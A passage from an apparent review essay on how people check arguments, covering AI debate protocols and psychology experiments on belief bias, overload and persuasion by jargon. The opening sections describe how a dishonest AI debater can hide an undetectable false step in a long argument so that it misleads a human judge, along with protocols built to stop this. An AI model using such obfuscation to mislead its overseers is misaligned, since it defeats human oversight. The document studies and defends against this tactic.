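The honest debater also has to defend an argument, a proof that the test for composite numbers works. The dishonest debater can reply that this proof must contain a mistake somewhere, though they can't say where. The judge then hears nearly the same dispute about both arguments, with one side saying that errors are unlikely enough for the argument to be trusted and the other saying that they are too likely. Any step the judge examines will be correct if it comes from the honest argument, and almost always correct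 if it comes from the dishonest one.

Suppose the dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who examines 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one. If all 20 are correct, the likelihood ratio in favour of the argument is 1 divided by 0.98, or about 1.02, so the judge has learned almost nothing. To have a 90% chance of finding the error, the judge would have to examine 900 steps.

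Skill helps less here than one might expect. An excellent mathematician is more likely than a novice to know that one of the claims about RSA-2048 is false, but is no more able to tell which one it is.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is notoriously hard, so failing to find the error in the dishonest argument is much weaker evidence of soundness than failing to find one in the well-understood proof. Such an explanation was harder to give in the physics arguments. A physicist may sense that an argument's approach is suspicious, but that sense comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to convey to someone who hasn't. Honest arguments also grew long. In one partly finished example with about thirty claims, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of individual claims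 to side with the honest debater.

These debates show that people can produce such arguments, but not how often they work. The researchers reported no success rate and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. They also thought the tactic mattered less in free discussion, where a dishonest debater has easier ways to confuse people.

### Attempts at a repair

If Alice writes out her whole argument in steps the judge can follow, Bob only needs to point to one bad step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a protocol of this kind that works even when the debaters have limited computing power. But the written argument can be very long. If an AI system reaches its answer in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, writing everything out takes a million steps. Alice could instead expand only one of the original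 steps, chosen by Bob, for a total of 2,000, but this works only if Bob knows which step is wrong.

One idea was for Bob to test whether Alice could know what she claimed. In the factoring case, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice where the factors of the result lay. If she got it wrong, the judge would know that she had been bluffing about the first number. But Bob can't always make up a problem whose answer he knows, because with some cryptographic puzzles, producing a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one. Alice might also say that she doesn't know, and the judge would then need some reason to think the two problems were equally hard.

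*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She scores points only if she is right about the direction of his error, and her score is proportional to the size of the error.

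Suppose her conclusion needs ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

(0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0

Saying "too high" also gains Alice nothing on average. Bob can say that her conclusion is false without contradicting himself, since he is sure that one of the ten subclaims fails. Alice therefore no longer benefits from an error that neither of them can find.

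Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still give each of them 90% and deny the conclusion, while being only ten percentage points off on each. Alice can show that he was wrong, but she gains little by it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest prover's success only when the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim changes from true to false (or the reverse) with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. The argument that needs all ten subclaims has a ρ of 10. If ρ is 4, Bob has to be at least 25 points off on some subclaim to deny a true conclusion outright, and that carries a larger penalty.

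The protocol first appeared in 2025 with a mistake in its main theorem. The original definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the others, and the July 2026 correction uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three researchers, now coauthors of the paper, found and fixed the error. With the new definition, an honest prover who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it wins against any estimator. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the prover's argument is stable.

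"On average" means over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The estimator needs only about as much computing power as the prover, provided each claim splits into just a few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with every extra subclaim.

### Sensitivity to single errors

Li, Xun and colleagues found a simpler protocol that works for each question separately (*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, 2026). Their main example is a claim people should believe if most published papers on its subject are sound and support it.

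Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random and the judge examines it, he has at least a 26% chance of exposing a lie. Ten such checks expose one about 96% of the time.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. If even one of those 50 doesn't, there is no majority, so Bob may have only a 2% chance of finding the lie by checking one at random. To be certain, he has to check all 50.

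The same calculation applies to chains of steps. The figures in the table are for an argument with the fewest false steps or papers that could make it fail.

| Argument | False steps or papers | Chance that one random check finds one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 20 steps, all needed | 1 | 5% | 19 |
| Chain of 1,000 steps, all needed | 1 | 0.1% | 950 |
| 50 of 99 papers | 1 | 2% | 48 |
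| 66 of 99 papers | 17 | 26% | 10 |
| 6,666 of 9,999 papers | 1,667 | 25% | 11 |

When two thirds of the papers are in favour, an argument from 9,999 papers needs only one more check than an argument from 99, though it is a hundred times as long. It also needs fewer checks than the chain of twenty steps. How hard an argument is to check depends less on its length than on how many errors would overturn it. Length matters a great deal when every step is necessary, as the two chains show.

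Li and colleagues make this exact with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, again written ρ, is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. When Alice claims 66 papers, each needs a weight of only 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. When she claims 50, each needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50. If Alice's conclusion is false and Bob picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of being false.

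Before the debate, everyone agrees on a maximum sensitivity, ρ. If Alice offers an argument above it, Bob points this out and she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim, Alice breaks it down, and after d rounds the judge examines the remaining claim. Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With a maximum sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, the probability is at least 1/64, so repeating the debate 200 times catches a lie at least about 96% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything over three rounds would mean examining 970,299 final claims.

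They also prove that no other method can do much better. If every stage of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any reliable checker needs a number of checks roughly proportional to ρ^d. The proof assumes, as nearly everyone working on debate has, that the checker can learn about human judgement only by asking questions.

Spot checks can work without an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They designed protocols in which a single untrusted system convinces a checker, provided the result would hold even if a small fraction of the judgements behind it were wrong. Suppose a result would hold with up to 5% of its judgements wrong. If the result is wrong, more than 5% of those judgements must be wrong, and 60 random checks will find one about 95% of the time, whether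 there are a thousand judgements or a million. The actual protocols also have to stop the system from misreporting which judgements it relied on. A result that depends on every judgement being right still requires checking every judgement, and the paper cites a 2025 proof that no such method works for every computation.

### True arguments that fail the test

A claim that rests on 50 papers out of 99 may be true, but under these rules an honest Alice will lose if she has no better argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because their protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are fragile. However, Alice needs only one stable argument, and she may be able to make one by adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

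Mathematical proofs are often unstable arguments, because one failed line can make the whole proof fail. However, Viteri and DeDeo found that many claims in real proofs have more than one source of support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical claims to a program that checks every line and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments, but Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020 that many important decisions lack them.

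The guarantees also depend on the judge being right about the small final claim. If 66 papers share a mistake that the judge can't recognise, checking ten of them won't help. Irving and colleagues raised this worry from the start, imagining a debate over a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to a single inference about "left adjoints" and "forgetful functors". In principle, the judge can check the inference's form without knowing what the words mean, even if the judge can keep only three statements of a long debate in mind at once. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether people can do this well is an empirical question.

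## Experiments on how people check reasoning, familiar and unfamiliar

To check one step of an argument, a listener has to hold several things in mind at once and see how they relate. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) measured how many things people can relate this way. Their 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with the kind of data in the test.

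The data were fictitious and concerned everyday topics such as cakes. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. If the preference is stronger for chocolate cake than for carrot cake, two variables interact. If icing increases that difference, three interact. If icing increases it more in rich cakes than in low-fat ones, four interact. Participants looked at a bar chart, completed a sentence to describe the pattern correctly, and said how confident they were. They couldn't work through the problem one piece at a time, because the effect of each variable depended on all the others.

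Halford and colleagues kept the amount of material as constant as they could. For example, two two-variable problems had eight bars in total, the same number as one three-variable problem. Even so, accuracy and speed dropped significantly from three variables to four. With five variables, participants did no better than chance.

Their confidence fell too. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, quotes participants saying "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track". These participants were good at the task, and they noticed when they were overloaded. Thirty is a small sample, but there is little reason to think people with less practice would manage more variables.

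Outside the laboratory, people rarely meet the limit so directly, because they split a problem into parts or combine several things into one. *Planning Following Stroke*, which uses the same theory of complexity, gives the example of velocity. Velocity relates distance to time, but a driver can treat it as one number on a dial. The driver then has less to think about, but can't tell from the dial alone how the speed would change if the same distance took longer.

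Long arguments depend on the listener's ability to hold a complex idea in mind as a single item. Once a speaker has argued for "a first cause", the listener can carry that phrase through ten more steps. To check whether the earlier steps established a first cause, the listener has to recall them while the speaker is already making later ones.

Halford says in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that an overloaded worker may become unable to proceed or, more seriously, may simplify the task and make the wrong decision. The cake problems were unlikely to make people simplify without realising it, since most people can tell when they have lost track of a bar chart, but this is harder to notice with prose.

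### Readers who think they have understood

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) asked 94 psychology students to read short texts and look for contradictions. An experimenter first pointed out and explained two contradictions in a practice text. The students could take as long as they liked and kept each text in front of them. If a text contained a contradiction, it was always between the last two sentences.

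One text reported that voters kept changing their party and their preferred candidate. In one version, the next sentence said that confusion among citizens might explain "this stability in the opinions of the electorate". In another, it said that confusion might keep citizens out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions".

After each text, the students rated their understanding from 1 to 4. Glenberg and colleagues counted an illusion of knowing when a student missed the contradiction but gave a rating of 3 or 4. When the text was a single paragraph, 6% of readings produced an illusion with the "this stability" wording and 15% with the "thus stabilizing" wording. When two introductory paragraphs came first, the figures were 23% and 51%.

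The wording probably matters because "this stability" refers back to something, so readers look for it in the earlier text and find the opposite. "Thus stabilizing" presents the stability as new information, which readers add to what came before. Arguments nearly always present their conclusions this way, after a "thus" or a "therefore".

The students weren't just skimming. They also reported contradictions in texts that had none, in 17% of the one-paragraph texts and 30% of the longer ones. And their sense of having understood was a very poor guide. In the hardest condition, 16 of the 18 students who found the contradiction rated their understanding 3 or 4, but so did 24 of the 29 who missed it. As a sign that a student had caught the error, a high rating therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.07. (Someone who spots a contradiction may also feel that they understood the text less well,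 which would push the ratio down.)

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand a text until they notice a sign that they don't, such as an unfamiliar technical term. They didn't test this directly. If they are right, readers who meet jargon at least have a sign that they may be lost, which they don't get when a bad step is written in ordinary words. That would fit the Third Way.

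In an earlier study of theirs, the contradiction was harder to notice because readers had to infer it from a 1,600-word text. Afterwards, 95% were confident they had understood the contradictory passage, and none mentioned the contradiction when interviewed. But only about half had been confident about an important passage in the middle of the text, so many may not have understood enough to notice the contradiction.

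Some readers seem to resolve a contradiction without noticing it. *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* tested what people remembered after reading contradictory paragraphs. Those who had noticed nothing often recalled only one of the two statements, recalled neither, or explained the contradiction away. The proposed explanation is that they held too firmly to their overall interpretation of the text or to their prior beliefs. A listener who already sees what an argument will conclude may forget or explain away a bad step in the same way.

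Familiarity can make false confidence worse. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated their understanding of 48 items on a seven-point scale, then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them worked. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings went down. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

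One reason, proposed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people may confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who often zips up a coat knows how to use a zip, but may not know how the zip works. Listeners might similarly think they understand an argument because they can repeat its conclusion and say what it is for, even if they couldn't reconstruct its steps. Rozenblit and Keil's participants found out how little they knew by trying to write down, step by step, how devices work, and few people do the same for an argument after hearing a lecture.

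### Four cards and a drinking age

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a task that tests whether people look for the cases that could prove a rule false. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, D, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The participant has to say which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

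Most people choose the A, or the A and the 3. The right answer is the A and the 7, which typically only about one person in ten chooses. Only a card with an A and no 3 can break the rule, and the 7 might have an A on its back. Turning over the 3 can't reveal a violation, because the rule allows any letter behind a 3.

Griggs and Cox (1982) gave students in Florida a version about drinking. The students had to imagine they were police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each card had a person's drink on one side and their age on the other.

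| Letters and numbers | Drinking | Could this card break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Beer | Yes |
| D | Cola | No |
| 3 | 22 years old | No |
| 7 | 16 years old | Yes |

Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. None of them solved the version with letters and numbers.

To choose the 7, people have to start from a case where the conclusion fails and ask whether the premise might still hold. A careful listener tests a doubtful step the same way. Students who could not do this at all with a rule about letters did it easily with a rule about beer, so at first sight concrete subject matter makes checking much easier.

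Psychologists have disagreed about the reason. Griggs and Cox thought the students were drawing on memory. Florida's drinking age was 19, and the students knew what breaking the law looked like. Concrete wording alone did not help. A rule linking destinations with means of transport, which had helped British students in an earlier study, did little for the students in Florida.

But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Cheng and Holyoak (1985) gave people a rule with hardly any content: to take action A, a person must first satisfy precondition P. About 60% chose the right cards, compared with about 20% for an ordinary card rule. Cheng and Holyoak concluded that people have learned general patterns for reasoning about permission and apply them even to cases they know nothing about. Cosmides (1989) proposed more narrowly that people are good at detecting cheats who take a benefit without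 meeting the requirement for it. Her participants did well on an invented tribe's rule that men could eat cassava root only if they had a facial tattoo.

The cheating theory has trouble explaining why people also do well with rules about precautions, such as the rule that anyone who clears up spilt blood must wear rubber gloves. Someone who breaks that rule isn't cheating anybody. *The Role of Probability in Indicative and Deontic Conditionals*, a thesis by Sutherland, cites work by Manktelow and Over suggesting that people are thinking about costs and benefits. The permission theory seems to explain the results better than the cheating theory, but neither supports a simple contrast between abstract and concrete rules. The rule about action A and precondition P is as abstract as the one about letters, yet people solve the task far more often with it.

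The two tasks also differ in their goals, since the participant in the letter version has to find out whether the rule is true, while the police officer takes the rule as given and looks for someone breaking it. Some wrong answers to the letter version may also be reasonable. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) mentions a model of the task in which people interpret the rule in different ways. Someone who takes it to work in both directions, so that a 3 also requires an A, has a good reason to turn over the 3.

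Probability may also affect how people check rules. Someone who wants to know whether ravens are black can sensibly look at some ravens, since searching everything that isn't black for a raven would be hopeless. Sutherland found evidence that people use probabilities of this kind when they reason about ordinary factual rules.

Cheng and Holyoak's result is probably more useful to a listener facing an abstract argument. If the listener can turn a step into a question about who might be breaking a rule, they may be able to check it without knowing the subject, but most steps in metaphysics or finance are hard to rephrase that way.

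### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

Versions of the card task differ in both subject and purpose. Experiments on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument valid or invalid by whether its conclusion is believable, keep more of the task the same. The psychologist Jonathan Evans reports in a textbook chapter that researchers have found this bias many times.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students short passages on topics such as smoking and police dogs. Each contained two premises, and the student had to say whether a conclusion followed. One argument went like this:

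- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world, both premises could be true and the conclusion false. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives an argument of the same form, which concludes that some cigarettes are not addictive. That doesn't follow either, but far fewer people are tempted to accept it.

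The table gives the percentage of answers accepting each kind of argument.

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Students rejected about nine in ten of the bad arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable. When it was believable, they accepted most of the bad arguments, and in the first experiment they accepted them as often as the good ones. Knowing about cigarettes helped students reject a bad argument only when its conclusion contradicted what they knew, and made them more likely to miss the flaw when the conclusion agreed with it.

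Accepting a believable conclusion was therefore weak evidence that the argument was valid, with a likelihood ratio between 1 and 1.4. For an unbelievable conclusion, the ratio was between about 5 and 9. But students also rejected around half of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, which is a serious drawback if some surprising claims are true.

These arguments had only two premises. One group in the second experiment saw just the premises, without the surrounding passage, and showed the same pattern. In the third experiment, students still accepted two-thirds of the bad arguments with believable conclusions, despite emphatic instructions to answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed. So a persuader doesn't need a long or dense argument to get a bad step past someone who already agrees with the conclusion.

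### Finding the flaw or just disliking the conclusion

People can reject a bad argument without finding what is wrong with it. In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues set out two main explanations of why an argument's validity affects people's judgments more when its conclusion is unbelievable. One is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The other is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow from premises. When the premises allow a conclusion without requiring it, people are unsure what to say and fall back on what they believe.

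Evans and colleagues doubted the first explanation because of what some students said when asked to think aloud. If people return to the premises when a conclusion is unbelievable, more students should have gone on to mention the premises after an unbelievable conclusion than after a believable one. The share who did so was 31% after unbelievable conclusions and 27% after believable ones, a gap far too small to account for the differences in the table.

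In the recordings, students tried to reason from the premises to the conclusion about a quarter of the time. When they did, they were considerably better at judging invalid arguments with believable conclusions and valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They accepted 54% of the former, compared with 73% to 78% when they began with the conclusion or mentioned only the conclusion. They accepted 70% of the latter, compared with 30% to 52% under the other two approaches.

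Starting from the premises made students worse at rejecting bad arguments with unbelievable conclusions. They accepted 19% of these arguments, while students who started from the conclusion accepted only 2% or 3%. In the second experiment, all six students who accepted such an argument and gave their reasoning mentioned both premises. Evans and colleagues think these students set their beliefs aside, reasoned from the premises and made a logical mistake.

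This is close to the worry about people who trust the step check over the conclusion check, on a very small scale. But the evidence is only a handful of answers, and in the same recordings, working from the premises prevented more errors than it caused. The figures also describe ways of tackling a problem rather than types of people, since most students changed what they relied on from one problem to the next.

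Later work has changed how psychologists interpret the table. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and asked whether people are really better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion is unbelievable. They used a model from signal detection theory, in which people accept an argument if it feels strong enough to pass some threshold. Valid arguments feel stronger on average, but some invalid arguments feel stronger than some valid ones. A believable conclusion could make valid and invalid arguments harder to tell apart, or just make people more willing to say "valid".

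Percentages alone can confuse a listener's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones with their threshold for accepting an argument. For example, a listener whose ability is close to the average in these studies might accept 92% of the valid arguments and 77% of the invalid ones with a low threshold, a gap of 15 points. With a high threshold, the same listener would accept 50% and 26%, a gap of 24 points. The wider gap makes the listener seem more discerning, even though only the threshold has changed.

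Trippas and colleagues found that, on average, people were about equally good at separating valid from invalid arguments whether or not the conclusion was believable, although a subset of the data suggests that more analytic people do better when the conclusion is unbelievable. So an unbelievable conclusion mostly makes people harder to convince, and doesn't usually help them find the flaw.

The result for the listener is much the same. In the example, the likelihood ratio of being convinced is still about 1.9 with the high threshold and 1.2 with the low one. But a listener who rejects an argument because of its conclusion can't say which step failed, and may have trouble when the persuader asks.

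Trippas and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which participants had to pick the one valid argument out of two, three or four. The arguments were abstract, so participants had no beliefs about the subject to help or mislead them. They chose correctly about 64%, 43% and 38% of the time, modestly better than the 50%, 33% and 25% expected from guessing.

Some of that sense may come from the wording. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* compared real arguments with "pseudo-logical" ones that shared only their surface features. When participants judged whether conclusions were believable, the surface features swayed them about three-quarters as much as the validity of the real arguments did. This somewhat supports the guess that listeners miss a quantifier shift because it reuses the right words in nearly the right order.

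Later studies have found the same pattern as the original experiments. In *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, participants were right 99% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 55% of the time when they conflicted, compared with 97% and 43% in the third experiment of 1983. *Effects of Depressed Mood on Syllogistic Reasoning* found a smaller difference. Participants were right 70% of the time for arguments about a normal garden and 63% for unbelievable ones about a "genetic garden". The effect of belief again depended on whether the argument was valid.

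### Experiments without a persuader

Evans and colleagues made half of their conclusions unbelievable so that they could compare them with believable ones. Someone trying to mislead a listener can instead choose the topic and put the weak step where the listener already agrees. The acceptance rates for bad arguments with believable conclusions, from 66% to 92%, are therefore probably a better guide to what a persuader could achieve than the average over all bad arguments.

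The participants also had advantages that audiences lack. Glenberg's students knew that there might be an error and could reread the text. Evans's students knew that their only job was to decide whether the conclusion followed. On the other hand, they had nothing at stake and nobody to question, while a customer listening to a salesman is suspicious from the start and can ask what happens if the price falls. It is hard to say which difference matters more. (Researchers have tested separately whether complex messages change people's attitudes.)

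Evans and colleagues also used only conclusions that people already had views about. Most listeners have no view on whether there was ever a time when nothing existed. The table doesn't show whether they would accept a flawed argument for such a conclusion, as if it were believable, or be as wary as they are of an unbelievable one. The online experiment's abstract arguments don't settle this either, because participants had to choose one of the arguments each time and couldn't reject them all.

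Hardly anyone in the belief-bias experiments needed persuading. The students who accepted the bad argument that some addictive things are not cigarettes presumably already believed its conclusion. A persuader wants people to accept a conclusion they don't yet hold, and might lead them to it through a series of plausible intermediate conclusions, as questioners did in Greek debating contests. An experiment on this would need arguments several steps long, and would have to vary how believable each intermediate conclusion is separately from whether it follows.

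## Experiments on whether complexity makes a message more persuasive

For decades, psychologists studying persuasion got conflicting results. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* quotes two reviewers who complained in 1974 that there were still few simple rules for changing people's attitudes. Around 1980, psychologists tried to explain the conflict with two theories, both of which proposed that people come to agree with a message in two different ways.

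Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguished a central route to persuasion, in which people think about the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they go by something easier to judge, such as who is speaking. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, made almost the same distinction between working through a message and applying a rule of thumb, such as "experts are usually right". Rules of thumb save effort but lead to more mistakes, so she expected people to use them mainly when little depended on the answer.

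Chaiken had 207 students each read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should adopt a trimester system. He gave two arguments or six, and earlier in the interview he had either praised undergraduates or insulted them. Students who expected to later discuss the topic agreed more when he gave six arguments, and his likeability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss something else agreed more when he was likeable, and the number of arguments made no difference.

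Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found much the same for expertise. Students heard a case for compulsory final-year exams, attributed to either a national commission on higher education or a high-school class. The source strongly influenced students with little at stake, while those with more at stake responded to the quality of the arguments.

Those experiments varied how much people cared, but even a listener who cares a great deal can't weigh arguments that are too complex to follow. Both theories predict that such a listener will rely on source cues instead, as in noticed overload. Neither predicts that complexity is persuasive in itself. It should help a speaker with weak arguments and strong credentials, and hurt one with strong arguments and weak credentials.

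Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, tested the prediction with a description of a new product whose inventor was either an expert or a novice. One study varied how long people could look at the description, and another varied how much background knowledge they had. The inventor's expertise affected people's judgments of the product only when they understood little of the description.

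Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) doubt that there are two routes. In their view, credentials and arguments are both evidence, and people weigh them in the same way. They argue that credentials seemed special only because experimenters usually stated them in a line and spread the arguments over a page. Their account still leads to nearly the same prediction about hard arguments, that people use whatever evidence they can process. It also makes relying on credentials look less like a mistake, since an expert's word is some evidence that a claim is true.

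### A mock trial about a chemical

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, paid 54 people from around Princeton, New Jersey, to act as jurors. The jurors watched an hour-long video of an invented trial in which a man blamed his cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. His employer admitted that he had been exposed to PCBs at work, so the only question was whether they had caused his cancer. One scientist testified for each side.

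The experimenters varied only the language and credentials of the plaintiff's scientist. In the simple version he said that PCBs had given animals liver disease, liver cancer and diseases of the immune system. In the complex version he spoke of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". The two versions were almost equally long, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that they conveyed the same information. His credentials were either impressive, with degrees from famous universities and 45 published articles, or modest, with degrees from obscure colleges and far fewer articles. The defence's scientist always had impressive credentials and used complex language.

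| Plaintiff's scientist | Jurors | Found for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, impressive credentials | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Complex, modest credentials | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Simple, impressive credentials | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Simple, modest credentials | 12 | 83% | 70% |

Cooper and colleagues concluded that credentials mattered only when the testimony was complex. With simple testimony, the scientist with modest credentials was slightly more persuasive, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

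The table also shows that jargon helped the scientist with impressive credentials and may have hurt the one with modest credentials, which the researchers had not predicted. They offered two speculative explanations. Jurors who had started relying on credentials may have taken the technical language as a further sign of authority, and plain speech from a distinguished professor may have disappointed people who expected something grander.

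With groups this small, a few jurors make a large difference. The 91% is 11 people out of 12, and the 64% below it is 10 out of 16. The paper gives the probability of such a gap arising by chance as 0.001, but Fisher's exact test on those counts gives about 0.18. The overall pattern, in which credentials matter more with complex testimony than with simple, has stronger support, with a probability of about 0.04. The jurors' estimates of the chance that PCBs were to blame support it more strongly still. But the jurors watched in 19 small groups, and the experimenters assigned whole groups to a version of the trial, so the sample is effectively smaller than 54.

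The complex testimony also may not have overwhelmed anyone. Jurors answered about seven of ten true-or-false questions correctly, whichever version they had seen. Perhaps those questions were too easy. Remembering that a study found tumours in rats is easier than judging whether the study shows what made a particular man ill.

A bigger limitation is that the trial could not show whether jargon hides a weak case, because all the jurors heard the same evidence. Researchers have tested this more directly by giving 120 people strong or weak arguments in easy or difficult wording. The strength of the arguments made less difference when the wording was difficult. One would expect this if difficulty lowers the likelihood ratio of being convinced (how much more likely a good argument is to convince people than a bad one), regardless of which side benefits.

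### Larger studies of expert witnesses

In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) tested whether an expert witness's credentials affect jurors. In three studies, 1,853 online mock jurors read about a murder trial in which a DNA analyst testified that genetic traces on the victim's car door came from the defendant. The analyst had either a doctorate or a bachelor's degree in molecular biology. Jurors rated the analyst with the doctorate as more expert in all three studies, but the degree had no significant effect on verdicts in any of them.

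Jurors who found the analyst's explanation more satisfying were more likely to vote guilty. In the first study, each extra point of satisfaction on a seven-point scale was associated with nearly double the odds of a guilty vote. The effect could partly run the other way, since jurors who already think the defendant is guilty may be more satisfied with an explanation that points to guilt. In the third study, the researchers rewrote the explanation to sound hesitant and muddled while keeping its content. Average satisfaction dropped only from 6.06 to 5.67, and verdicts did not change significantly.

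Gittings and colleagues kept the standard explanation as free of jargon as the subject allowed, so this result may be consistent with the PCB trial, where credentials also made no difference when the testimony was simple. But they chose this kind of DNA evidence partly because it is unfamiliar and complex. If a difficult subject were enough to make jurors rely on credentials, the doctorate should have had some effect. Jurors may rely on credentials because of difficult language rather than a difficult subject, or the difference between a doctorate and a bachelor's degree may be too small to have an effect.

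The earlier studies they review are inconclusive. One found that jurors rely more on credentials as scientific techniques become more complex. Another found that complex evidence made female experts less influential than male ones, and a third found the opposite.

### Messages that lose by being hard

Confusing people often fails to persuade them. In 1974 the psychologist Alice Eagly made a message hard to follow by putting its sentences in random order. Chaiken cites her work among studies in which people changed their opinions more when they understood the arguments well. Cooper and colleagues object that a shuffled message makes no sense, whereas an expert who is hard to follow usually does. The objection seems fair, but it leaves open how hard to follow a speaker can be and still persuade people. *Changing minds*, an experiment on arguments about health care and the NAFTA trade agreement,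 notes that earlier research gave no clear prediction about whether hard or easy arguments would be more persuasive.

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford students, and 86% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then tested whether complicated language had that effect.

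In his first experiment, 71 students read part of an application to a graduate programme in English and decided whether to admit the applicant. He left some extracts unchanged and replaced words in others with their longest synonyms. On a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain admission), the unchanged extracts averaged 0.67. Extracts with a third of the eligible words replaced averaged −0.17, and those with all of them replaced averaged −2.1. The longer words did not make either good or bad essays more convincing.

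Mechanically replacing short words with long ones could have produced bad prose, so in another experiment Oppenheimer replaced the long words in a wordy sociology abstract with shorter ones. Readers of the version with shorter words rated its author more intelligent, at 4.80 versus 4.26 on a seven-point scale.

He also used two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, one plainer than the other. Half the readers knew who had written it.

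| | Plainer translation | More complex translation |
|---|---|---|
| "By Descartes" | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Anonymous | 4.7 | 4.0 |

Readers rated the author as considerably more intelligent when they were told he was Descartes, but they still rated him lower when they read the worse translation. This makes it harder to conclude from the PCB trial that prestigious people benefit from being obscure.

The two results may not conflict, because Oppenheimer's readers judged how clever an author was, while the jurors judged whether a claim was true. Stanford students could also understand the longer words, as he points out, so they could see that the words were unnecessary. A juror who doesn't know what hepatomegalocytosis is can't tell whether "liver disease" would have been enough.

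Oppenheimer's evidence also has weaknesses. His samples ranged from 27 to 85 students, and on a two-sided test the Descartes result would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold. Still, similar results from several small experiments are stronger evidence than a result from just one.

### Equations and brain scans that explain nothing

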